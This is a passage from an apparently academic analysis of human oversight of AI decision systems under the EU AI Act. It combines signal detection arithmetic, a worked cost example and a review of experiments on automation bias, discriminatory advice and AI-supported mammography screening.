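The hit rate is the share of wrong decisions she flags, the false alarm rate is the share of correct decisions she flags, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Unlike sensitivity, the threshold is partly a matter of choice. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a psychology article, describes the threshold as adjustable according to the payoffs of hits and false alarms.

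Rarity affects where the threshold should be. Correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1 in this office. If the overseer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she should intervene only when what she sees is at least 49 times as likely to come from a wrong decision as from a correct one. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a needless intervention, the figure falls to about 5. The table assumes the standard model with two bell curves of equal width:

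| Sensitivity (d′) | Threshold | Errors caught, of 200 | Correct decisions flagged, of 9,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Neutral (1 to 1) | 168 | 1,555 |
| 2 | Adjusted for rarity (49 to 1) | 34 | 16 |
| 3 | Adjusted for rarity (49 to 1) | 116 | 25 |

The overseer in the middle row is attentive and reasons perfectly, yet she catches only one error in six, because when errors are this rare, most decisions that look suspicious are correct. She makes about 181 mistakes in total, compared with 200 if she had approved everything unread. A low catch rate therefore does not prove laziness or automation bias.

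An overseer with a sensitivity of 2 could catch more errors by lowering her threshold, but to catch 116 she would also flag about 350 correct decisions. With a sensitivity of 3, she could catch the same number with only 25 false alarms. Better information therefore helps much more than an instruction to be vigilant.

People seem to adjust to rarity. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants judged whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from an AI prediction. They showed little or no bias when mismatches were as common as matches, but considerable bias when mismatches were rare. The harm a miss could cause should move the threshold the other way, which applies proportionality to a single judgement. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* recommends that software for checking pills flag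 possible errors readily, because a false alarm causes a minor disruption and a miss could give a patient the wrong drug.

The two theories together give a rough guide to what each measure does:

| Measure | Kind | Condition it mainly affects | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert based on data the overseer would not otherwise see | Technical | Epistemic access | Raises sensitivity |
| Training on the system's known errors | Organisational | Potentially all four | Raises sensitivity |
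| More time per case | Organisational | Epistemic access, causal power | Raises sensitivity |
| Written reasons for every override | Organisational | Fitting intentions, which it may weaken | Raises the threshold |
| No penalty for honest overrides | Organisational | Fitting intentions | Lowers the threshold |
| Planted test errors | Both | Self-control | Lowers the threshold by making errors seem less rare |
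| Working override control | Technical | Causal power | None; it matters after detection |

Some measures can either improve or worsen oversight. An alert makes flagged decisions look more suspicious, but it can also make unflagged ones look safe, so that the overseer misses errors she would otherwise have caught. An overseer's sensitivity to unfairness may be close to zero, however good she is, because unfair patterns show only when somebody compares groups of cases.

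### A worked example

Detecting an error is not enough to correct it. According to Gaube and colleagues, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must then be capable of acting, and the intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. If capability and feasibility count as one step, correcting an error in the public office takes four steps.

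Suppose that an error is visible in the information on the overseer's screen with a probability of 0.9. She notices a visible error with a probability of 0.6, understands what she has noticed with 0.8, and is able to act on what she has understood with 0.5. These figures are invented, and measured detection rates vary widely between tasks. Of the 200 errors, 180 are visible, she notices 108, understands about 86 and corrects about 43:

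200 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 43

The office considers two improvements. A technical measure, an alert, would raise "noticed" from 0.6 to 0.9. Organisational measures, more authority and time, would raise "can act" from 0.5 to 0.9.

| Measures | Noticed | Can act | Errors caught | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0.5 | 43 | – |
| Alert | 0.9 | 0.5 | 65 | 22 |
| Authority and time | 0.6 | 0.9 | 78 | 35 |
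| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 117 | 73 |

The separate gains add up to about 56 corrections, but the two measures together gain 73 because their effects multiply. With the alert alone, the overseer notices 54 more errors but cannot act on half of those she understands, so she corrects only 22 more. Once she has authority and time, the same alert leads to 39 more corrections. Even a perfect alert would bring total corrections only to 72 if she still lacked authority in half the cases.

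The same figures illustrate the case for proportionality. If the system issues parking permits and each error costs somebody €100, the 73 extra corrections are worth about €7,300 a year. If it decides on disability pensions and each error costs €50,000, they are worth about €3.7 million. Suppose both measures together cost €60,000 a year. The corrections would be worth about 60 times that for pensions, but for parking permits the measures would cost about eight times what the corrections are worth, and even ALARP might not require them.

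The number of decisions matters as well as the severity of errors. A national permit system with 10 million decisions a year and the same error rate would gain about €7.3 million from the two measures, even if each error cost only €100. The cost of overseers' time would rise with the number of cases much more than the cost of the alert software. The cheapest proportionate oversight may therefore rely more on technical measures for large numbers of small harms than for a few grave ones.

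### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Multiplying the four figures is valid as long as each one counts only the errors that got past the step before. The calculation also assumes that improving one step leaves the others unchanged, which is doubtful because the errors that only an alert reveals may well be subtler than the rest. If the overseer understands just 40 per cent of these extra errors, the two measures together catch 97 errors, not 117. The joint gain of 54 is still larger than the 45 that the measures would bring separately, so the argument for combining them still holds but is weaker.

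The case for combining measures would not hold for every kind of dependence between the steps of oversight. If an alert arrives only after a payment has gone out, the overseer can't prevent the error, however much authority they have, so the alert and the authority don't reinforce each other. A tired overseer may fail at noticing, understanding and acting all at once. Shorter shifts would improve all three steps, so one organisational measure could achieve what takes two measures in the example.

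Measures that work on the same step tend to overlap in effect. If training alone would raise "noticed" from 0.6 to 0.8, and training and the alert each catch a fixed share of what the overseer would otherwise miss, the two together raise it to 0.95. The alert alone gains 22 corrections and training alone gains 14, but together they gain only 25. They overlap even though the alert is technical and the training is organisational, while an alert and a working override control, which are both technical, could reinforce each other much more. The theory therefore supports covering every step, and combining technical and organisational measures is worthwhile mainly because steps like noticing and acting often need different kinds.

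Overseers also overturn correct decisions, which the example has ignored so far. Suppose that before the improvements the overseer wrongly overturns 0.3 per cent of the 9,800 correct decisions, creating 29 new errors. The alert and the extra authority make her intervene more, and the share rises to 1 per cent, or 98 new errors. Her net effect was 14 fewer errors a year before the improvements and is 19 fewer after them, so the two measures reduce errors by 5 a year instead of 73. The result is better if a wrong override does less harm than a missed error, for instance because it only leads to a second review. But an office that counts corrections and ignores wrong overrides will overestimate the benefit of its oversight.

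Rights are the hardest part of the calculation because violations of them are difficult to quantify, as Grozdanovski and De Cooman point out in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*. Valuing a wrongly refused pension at €50,000 may account for the lost income, but not for the wrong of refusing it because of the applicant's ethnicity. The total can hide that wrong completely, because the annual saving is the same whether the 83 remaining errors all fall on one minority or are spread evenly.

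Critics see this as a flaw in the Act itself. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Almada and Petit, in *The EU AI Act*, warn that mixing the two traditions could give people too little of both. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* offers a partial answer by proposing to judge residual risk by legal standards as well as by quantity, so that systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable however small the numbers. In practice, an office could compare measures such as an alert and longer reviews in money terms, while ruling out certain outcomes, such as discrimination, whatever the saving.

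### Design changes before instructions and training

Safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard by design, then to add protective devices, and only then to rely on warnings, instructions and training. EU medical device law sets out this order explicitly. Article 9(5) of the AI Act lists the same three kinds of measure in the same order: design and development, then mitigation and control of risks the provider cannot eliminate, then information and, where appropriate, training for deployers. The Act does not call this an order of priority, but control measures are for risks that design has not eliminated, so it is fairly clear that design comes before control.

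A design change is preferred because it works on every decision and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. In the public office, 157 of the 200 errors get past the overseer before any improvement. Adding the alert, authority and time reduces this to 83. If the provider instead halved the error rate and the office left oversight as it was, 78 errors would get past her, and no additional correct decisions would be at risk of a wrong override. Combining all these measures would leave 42 errors.

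This is an argument against a standard that treats technical and organisational measures as interchangeable, or that gives credit for having some of each. A provider should not be able to make up for a poor model by recommending a training course. But the order does not simply put technical measures above organisational ones. An alert and a fixed limit on an insulin pump's dose are both technical, but the alert ranks lower because somebody has to respond to it. Some of what overseers need, such as a control that reverses a decision, also depends on the system's design.

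A better-designed system still needs oversight, and the overseer's job becomes harder in one respect. If the error rate falls from 2 to 1 per cent, correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1. The careful overseer with a sensitivity of 2 then raises her threshold further and catches about 10 per cent of errors instead of 17. Far fewer errors get through overall, so the improvement is still well worth making, but the provider cannot assume that oversight will keep catching the same share of the remaining errors. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 9* summarises risk management under the Act as a continuous process, and this possible drop in the share of errors caught is one practical reason to repeat it after an update.

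Article 9 also requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will use the system. So although design comes first, the provider cannot do it properly without knowing something about these people.

### Can oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

All of this assumes that somebody has already decided to use the system. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that oversight rules distort that decision by making faulty or unjust systems look safe enough to adopt. He examined 41 policy documents and concluded that they rely on an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack.

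One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and there is no reason to use it if it may not change any. He argues similarly that an agency that expects its staff to override a tool all the time should fix the tool or stop using it.

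The worked example shows how false security could arise without dishonesty. A provider might assume that overseers catch 117 of the 200 errors and judge the remaining 83 acceptable. If the deployer never gives overseers the authority and time, and the alert does not work as intended, they catch only 43 errors and the other 157 affect the public. The provider's risk assessment would still look sound on paper.

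Like the EDPS, Green also objects that overseers become scapegoats. After a facial recognition match led police in Detroit to arrest the wrong man, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and he and the vendors were responsible for its use.

The four conditions provide a reply to the charge about blame. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An overseer who lacked any of these has a good argument in a dispute, but a manager may still blame her. Sterz and colleagues also warn against treating their definition as a legal one.

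They also reply to the charge that oversight does not work. They accept that the evidence is mixed but point to cases in which operators did identify a system's errors, and they urge critics not to dismiss oversight before it is clear what effective oversight would be. An overseer can check a system that predicts better than she does if she has useful information that the system lacks, such as the contents of a letter in the applicant's file, and can tell when it matters. Green doubts that people can check such a system, and his doubt is justified where the overseer has no such information.

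Oversight also has purposes besides catching errors. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, cites work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that identifies eight roles a human in the loop may have, including improving accuracy and limiting the harm from bad outcomes. An applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her case even if that person rarely changes the result. But an agency could defend a useless check by claiming it serves one of the other roles, so it should say in advance which role the check is meant to serve.

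Green would keep oversight, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it. The agency would test this in the laboratory with laypeople, then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, and it is compatible with proportionality because he would apply it only above a certain level of stakes.

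His argument is strongest where a system is unjust even when it works. Perfect oversight of facial recognition would remove the wrong matches, which would make the surveillance more effective and harder to campaign against. Where a decision calls for a lot of individual discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he recommends leaving the decision to people alone rather than supervising the algorithm more closely. A standard that only adds oversight as risk rises would miss the option of not using the algorithm. The AI Act includes that option in two places. Article 5 bans some uses outright, and a provider may not sell a high-risk system unless it judges the residual risk acceptable, although the provider has an interest in selling it.

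## What controlled experiments show about overseers and measures

Green doubts that people can check a system that predicts better than they do, while Sterz and colleagues think they can under the right conditions. Experiments can help settle this because the researchers know which outputs are wrong and can count how many of these errors people correct. Researchers can also test a measure, such as an explanation or a second reviewer, by comparing a group that has it with one that doesn't.

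Most of these experiments study people who make decisions with AI advice, such as doctors and recruiters, and few study people whose only task is to supervise a system. The results therefore apply best when the decision-maker is also the last check on the output, and less well when someone reviews decisions afterwards, such as a senior radiologist who audits last month's scans.

### Does a person improve on the system alone?

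*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

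People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison matters more for oversight, because if a system makes better decisions alone than with a person checking it, the check lowers the average quality of decisions.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46 (0.28 to 0.66). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with a g of −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

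| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their tentative explanation is that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, Green is largely right about systems that outperform their overseers, and systems will do so on more tasks as AI improves.

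Oversight may still be useful despite these results. Gaube and colleagues use "synergy" to mean that a person and a machine together outperform both the person alone and the machine alone, and it is the most demanding of their three forms of success. An overseer who catches a few serious errors may be worth having even if she wrongly changes some low-stakes decisions, but a simple accuracy score counts both kinds of mistake equally. The results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or office.

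In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Their average result was positive but very uncertain, at 0.22 (−0.42 to 0.87). The evidence against the usual arrangement is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any alternative.

### Do professionals correct discriminatory advice?

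In a 2023 online experiment, the JRC tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct an AI that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers had 528 members of the public act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job, and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality. They strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics.

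Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. One group had no AI, a second had a fair model and a third had a generic model. Both AI groups could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with a fair model and became a preference for men with a generic one. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair models did not reduce nationality bias. The paper shows the sizes of these shifts only in charts.

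The professionals did not follow either kind of model very closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely above chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice, and say they did not find automation bias. Yet the generic advice still changed which gender the professionals favoured, so overseers can pass on a system's bias even when they ignore much of its advice.

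The experiment varied both the design of the model, which is a technical measure, and the accompanying notice. Everyone with a generic model received the warning, so its separate effect is unknown. But the warning was not enough to make people follow a discriminatory model less than a fair one, which is discouraging for a rule like Article 14(4)(b) that covers only awareness of a bias.

The experiment did not vary any organisational measure. Participants' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, so they had no financial reason to be fair. Most would have earned more by following either model throughout. In interviews afterwards, 13 of them said that at work they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a system. A second experiment could vary that guidance or the pay.

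EU Policy Lab (2025), the JRC unit behind the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people who compare two applicants at a time without special training or feedback. It can't show how well a recruiter would do with such training and feedback, or with a monthly breakdown of results by gender.

### Explanations, accuracy ratings and feedback

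The explanations in the JRC experiment did not stop professionals from following discriminatory advice. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. They suggest that researchers put less effort into these features and more into how to divide work between people and AI.

A later reanalysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, gives a more hopeful account of explanations. In most of the experiments, participants could not learn from experience because they were not told whether their decisions had been right. Explanations were associated with gains when participants got this feedback and with losses when they did not, plausibly because people need feedback to learn when an explanation is a good sign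 that the AI is right.

This is some of the best evidence that technical and organisational measures depend on each other. Explanations are a technical measure, but giving doctors feedback outside the laboratory is usually an organisational one, because someone has to find out what happened to the patient and tell the doctor. However, the reanalysis compares separate experiments, which may differ in more than feedback, and it recommends new experiments that vary feedback directly.

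Feedback doesn't always work, either. In two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had doctors treat fictitious patients whom an AI had wrongly classified as either very or barely sensitive to a medicine. Both kinds of patient responded equally well, but the doctors struggled to learn this even though they saw each patient's outcome. An employer that gives overseers feedback should therefore also check whether they have drawn the right conclusions from it.

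One technical measure helped doctors resist bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (1.4 to 13.9).

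The trial tested both additions together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light is more likely to have helped because it gave doctors information about the particular case. It was based on the average judgement of three language models from different families, which makes it closer to a second opinion than to a model's confidence in its own answer. However, if all the models make the same mistake, the light will be green even though the answer is wrong.

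Another popular proposal is forced reflection, in which the software makes people give their own answer before it shows the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. None of these experiments compared this order with showing the AI's answer straight away, but some used it to record how people changed their minds.

In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear and then saw the AI's answer. Their answer differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to the AI's in 79 per cent of those. They were right in 96 per cent of the cases where they switched, but in only 32 per cent of those where they kept their own. Answering first did not make them unwilling to change their minds, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether answering first made them think harder.

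### Training, time pressure and accountability

There is much less experimental evidence on organisational measures. Even trials that involve training rarely compare trained participants with untrained ones.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers gave one group the unaltered recommendations and planted errors in three of the six for the other group.

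| | Unaltered advice | Errors in half the cases | Adjusted difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six cases. If the whole effect came from the three cases with errors, the doctors' reasoning scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. The doctors could also ignore the AI, though about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

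The trial varied only the quality of the advice, so it did not test any oversight measure. Bad advice still misled doctors who had 20 hours of training, but the training may have helped, because untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Training may help more with using good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors who had a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. According to the summary in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants' median scores were 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it, so the doctors gained little from a tool that was better at the cases than they were.

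*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that some later studies found larger benefits when doctors also had training in AI. But an overseer needs to resist bad advice as well as use good advice, and a course that only makes doctors more comfortable with AI could make them worse at resisting bad advice. A standard that requires training should therefore specify what overseers must be able to do afterwards, such as spot a certain share of planted errors.

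None of these trials varied time pressure. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, while the officials in the aid example had about a minute and a half. If trained doctors miss many errors even with more than 12 minutes, hurried officials probably miss more, but we would need an experiment to measure how many more.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. Regulators' advice to protect overseers from penalties, or to tell them that they bear final responsibility, is therefore mostly untested. These two approaches could easily have opposite effects on how often overseers override a system.

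### How far expertise protects

Article 26 requires overseers to be competent, and a hospital would most obviously comply by choosing experienced doctors. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how much experience helps. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggestion that the radiologists were told was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

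| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to accuracy when the suggestion was right. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still erred in more than half of cases. The groups were small, and the standard deviations for wrong suggestions were 9 to 14 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

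The size of the drop may also mislead. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment cannot show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have misjudged without one. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* reports simulated consultations in which doctors who saw a wrong AI suggestion gave the same wrong answer in 56.9 per cent of cases. Doctors who did not see it also gave that answer in 40.4 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some errors that look like automation bias occur because the case is hard enough to mislead both the doctor and the AI.

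*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a small study, found that more experienced readers were less swayed by the AI's false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

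*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested people diagnosing ear infections with a made-up AI that was right 86 per cent of the time. Medical students were the most prone to automation bias, followed by the least experienced doctors.

When the AI is right, experts have the opposite problem of trusting it too little. In the study of ear images, professors accepted conflicting advice in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 84 per cent for senior residents and 80 per cent for junior ones. Professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it, and junior residents in only 8 of 48. The professors were better at judging when to reject advice, but even they would have done better by accepting it more often. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of a disease of the oesophagus, examiners disregarded correct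 AI suggestions and made the wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. The experts were more likely than the non-experts to abandon a correct first answer even though the AI agreed with it.

In signal detection terms, experts seem to be both better at telling right outputs from wrong ones and more willing to intervene. That willingness helps when the system is mediocre but does harm when it is excellent. If a hospital replaces its AI tool with a much better one, its most senior overseers may therefore begin to introduce more errors than they remove.

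Expertise protects overseers only partly, so a job title is weak evidence that somebody will catch a system's mistakes. A hospital would get much better evidence by testing the overseers it has chosen, both on cases where the AI is right and on cases where it is wrong. A provider should not assume that it can test an interface on the general public instead. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* responded to AI advice quite differently from the laypeople in an earlier study, who had sorted paintings by period with nothing at stake, although Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant across their experiments.

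### A breast-screening trial with review scaled to risk

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in southwest Sweden tested whether an AI score could determine which scans need a second reader. It comes closer than the other experiments to testing whether oversight should increase with risk.

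Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other group, a commercial system called Transpara scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 per cent that scored 10.

In the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), radiologists could see Transpara's score from the start. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but the radiologists were told to switch on the marks only after reading the scan themselves. This instruction is a mild version of forced reflection. For the highest-scoring 1 per cent of scans, they were told to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding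 was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, later reported on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening, after screening has failed to find them. These are the best measure of what the radiologists missed. The main results were:

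| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| False positives | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers than the control group with 48,444 fewer readings, or about 5.5 cancers per 1,000 readings compared with 2.4. The false positive rate was nearly the same in both groups. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, and the AI group did not find more low-grade early cancers. This matters because some cancers grow so slowly that treating them does more harm than leaving them alone.

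The result for interval cancers is less certain. The researchers wanted to rule out a rate more than 20 per cent higher than in the control group, and they narrowly did, since the confidence interval ends at 18 per cent. There were roughly 82 interval cancers under the new arrangement and 93 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that the new arrangement was not much worse on this measure, but does not prove that it was better. Screening under the new arrangement did find a larger share of all the cancers, 80.5 per cent against 73.8 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

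#### What the trial tested

MASAI changed technical measures (the scores and marks) and organisational ones (the number of readers and the instructions for recalling women) at the same time. The scores and marks probably account for most of the extra cancers found, since removing the second reader is unlikely to help the first one find more. Scaling the review mostly saved work. Two radiologists reading every scan with AI might have found more than 338 cancers, but the trial had no such group.

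The visible score was meant to influence the radiologists. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias", because radiologists should be quicker to suspect cancer in a group of scans where it is common and slower where it is rare. In the previous section's terms, the score adjusts their threshold. The danger is that a radiologist looks less carefully at a scan with a low score that does contain a cancer, when nobody else will read it.

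The MASAI radiologists were told to recall all the scans with the very highest scores except obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them. This contrasts sharply with the laboratory study by Dratsch and colleagues. However, the MASAI radiologists were mostly very experienced, and 11 of the 16 read over 5,000 scans a year. They also worked with a real system and could learn how it behaved.

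The radiologists may have improved with practice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 after the first 80,033 women, a gain of about 20 per cent. The gain for the whole trial was 29 per cent. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned from seeing what happened to the women they recalled, which would fit the reanalysis of feedback and explanations. But the confidence intervals overlap substantially, so the increase may not be real.

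How people and AI divide the work may matter too. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If the AI scored a scan above a set level, it went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI in other ways raised detection by only 4 to 5 per cent. They think the difference from MASAI may come from the software or from how it fits into the radiologists' work, but the studies do not separate these explanations.

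#### Cases, not systems

MASAI graded cases by risk within one system, so it can't show whether a high-risk system, such as a CV sorter, needs more oversight than a low-risk one, such as a tool that schedules appointments. It supports the EDPS's advice to review more of the higher-risk cases, at least where a good risk score exists and each case still gets some human attention. In MASAI, one radiologist read even the scans with the lowest risk scores, but an aid office that reviews only a sample would leave most families' cases without any human review.

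The score also measures only part of the risk. It ranks scans by the probability of cancer, not by the probability that the AI is wrong or by how severe a missed cancer would be. A cancer that the AI overlooks gets a low score and therefore less review.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at scans of women whose cancers were already known. With the version of Transpara used in MASAI, 87.1 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening scored 10, but only 45.0 per cent of the interval cancers, which screening had missed, did. Under the MASAI rules, the remaining interval cancers, more than half, would have had just one reader. A second reader would not always have helped, because some of these cancers were probably invisible at the time. A newer version of the software improved the score mostly for cancers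 that radiologists were already finding, with 93.5 per cent of them scoring 10 and the share of interval cancers almost unchanged at 44.5 per cent.

The EDPS's call for representative samples applies here too. If a second reader checked a random sample of low-scoring scans, a hospital would lose some of the saved time but would find out if the score started to fail for a particular group of patients.

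### What experiments cannot show

Testing whether technical and organisational measures depend on each other takes at least four groups: one with neither measure, one with only the technical measure, one with only the organisational measure and one with both. None of the experiments here has this design. The traffic-light trial varied only a technical measure, MASAI changed both kinds together, and the reanalysis of explanations and feedback compared studies designed for other purposes. The view that the measures depend on each other is plausible, but for now it rests on theory and indirect evidence.

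The experiments here also did not test scaling oversight to risk. None gave systems with different levels of risk different amounts of oversight and then measured the harm.

Many experiments also make errors far more common than they are in practice. In the mammography study, 30 per cent of the later suggestions were wrong, and in each of the two ChatGPT trials, at least one group had errors in half the cases. People tend to intervene less when errors are rare, so laboratory detection rates could overstate how many errors people catch in everyday work. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than a system's own mistakes.

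On the other hand, people may take less care when no patient can come to harm. *Do as AI say*, a 2021 study of how doctors respond to faulty advice, acknowledges this problem. It used only eight cases so that enough doctors would finish, and its web tool could not fully convey the risk of a real decision. The two distortions work in opposite directions but may not cancel out.

Most experiments are also short. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that researchers usually measured task performance and seldom patient outcomes. A 75-minute session can't show whether doctors lose their skills or stop reading alerts after a year. MASAI is an exception because it ran for about 20 months in ordinary clinics and followed the women for two more years, but it tested only one AI product in one country's screening programme.

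Experiments are least helpful where people disagree about the right answer. No test can settle whether a hiring decision was fair in the way a biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether an employer's overseer must accept the provider's idea of fairness, and points out that the standard for a correct outcome can change. Without an agreed standard, an experimenter cannot mark an individual override as right or wrong. The JRC partly avoided this problem by comparing the choices of whole groups, a method that can detect a bias in favour of men but cannot show which of the rejected women a recruiter should have hired.

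## What deployed systems and investigated failures show

Unlike most experiments, records from systems in daily use show what overseers do on an ordinary working day, when more cases are waiting. Official investigations can also reveal what happened inside the company or ministry where an overseer failed. Both kinds of evidence are worse than experiments at isolating the effect of a single measure, but they cover conditions that laboratories leave out, such as staffing, pay and fear of superiors.

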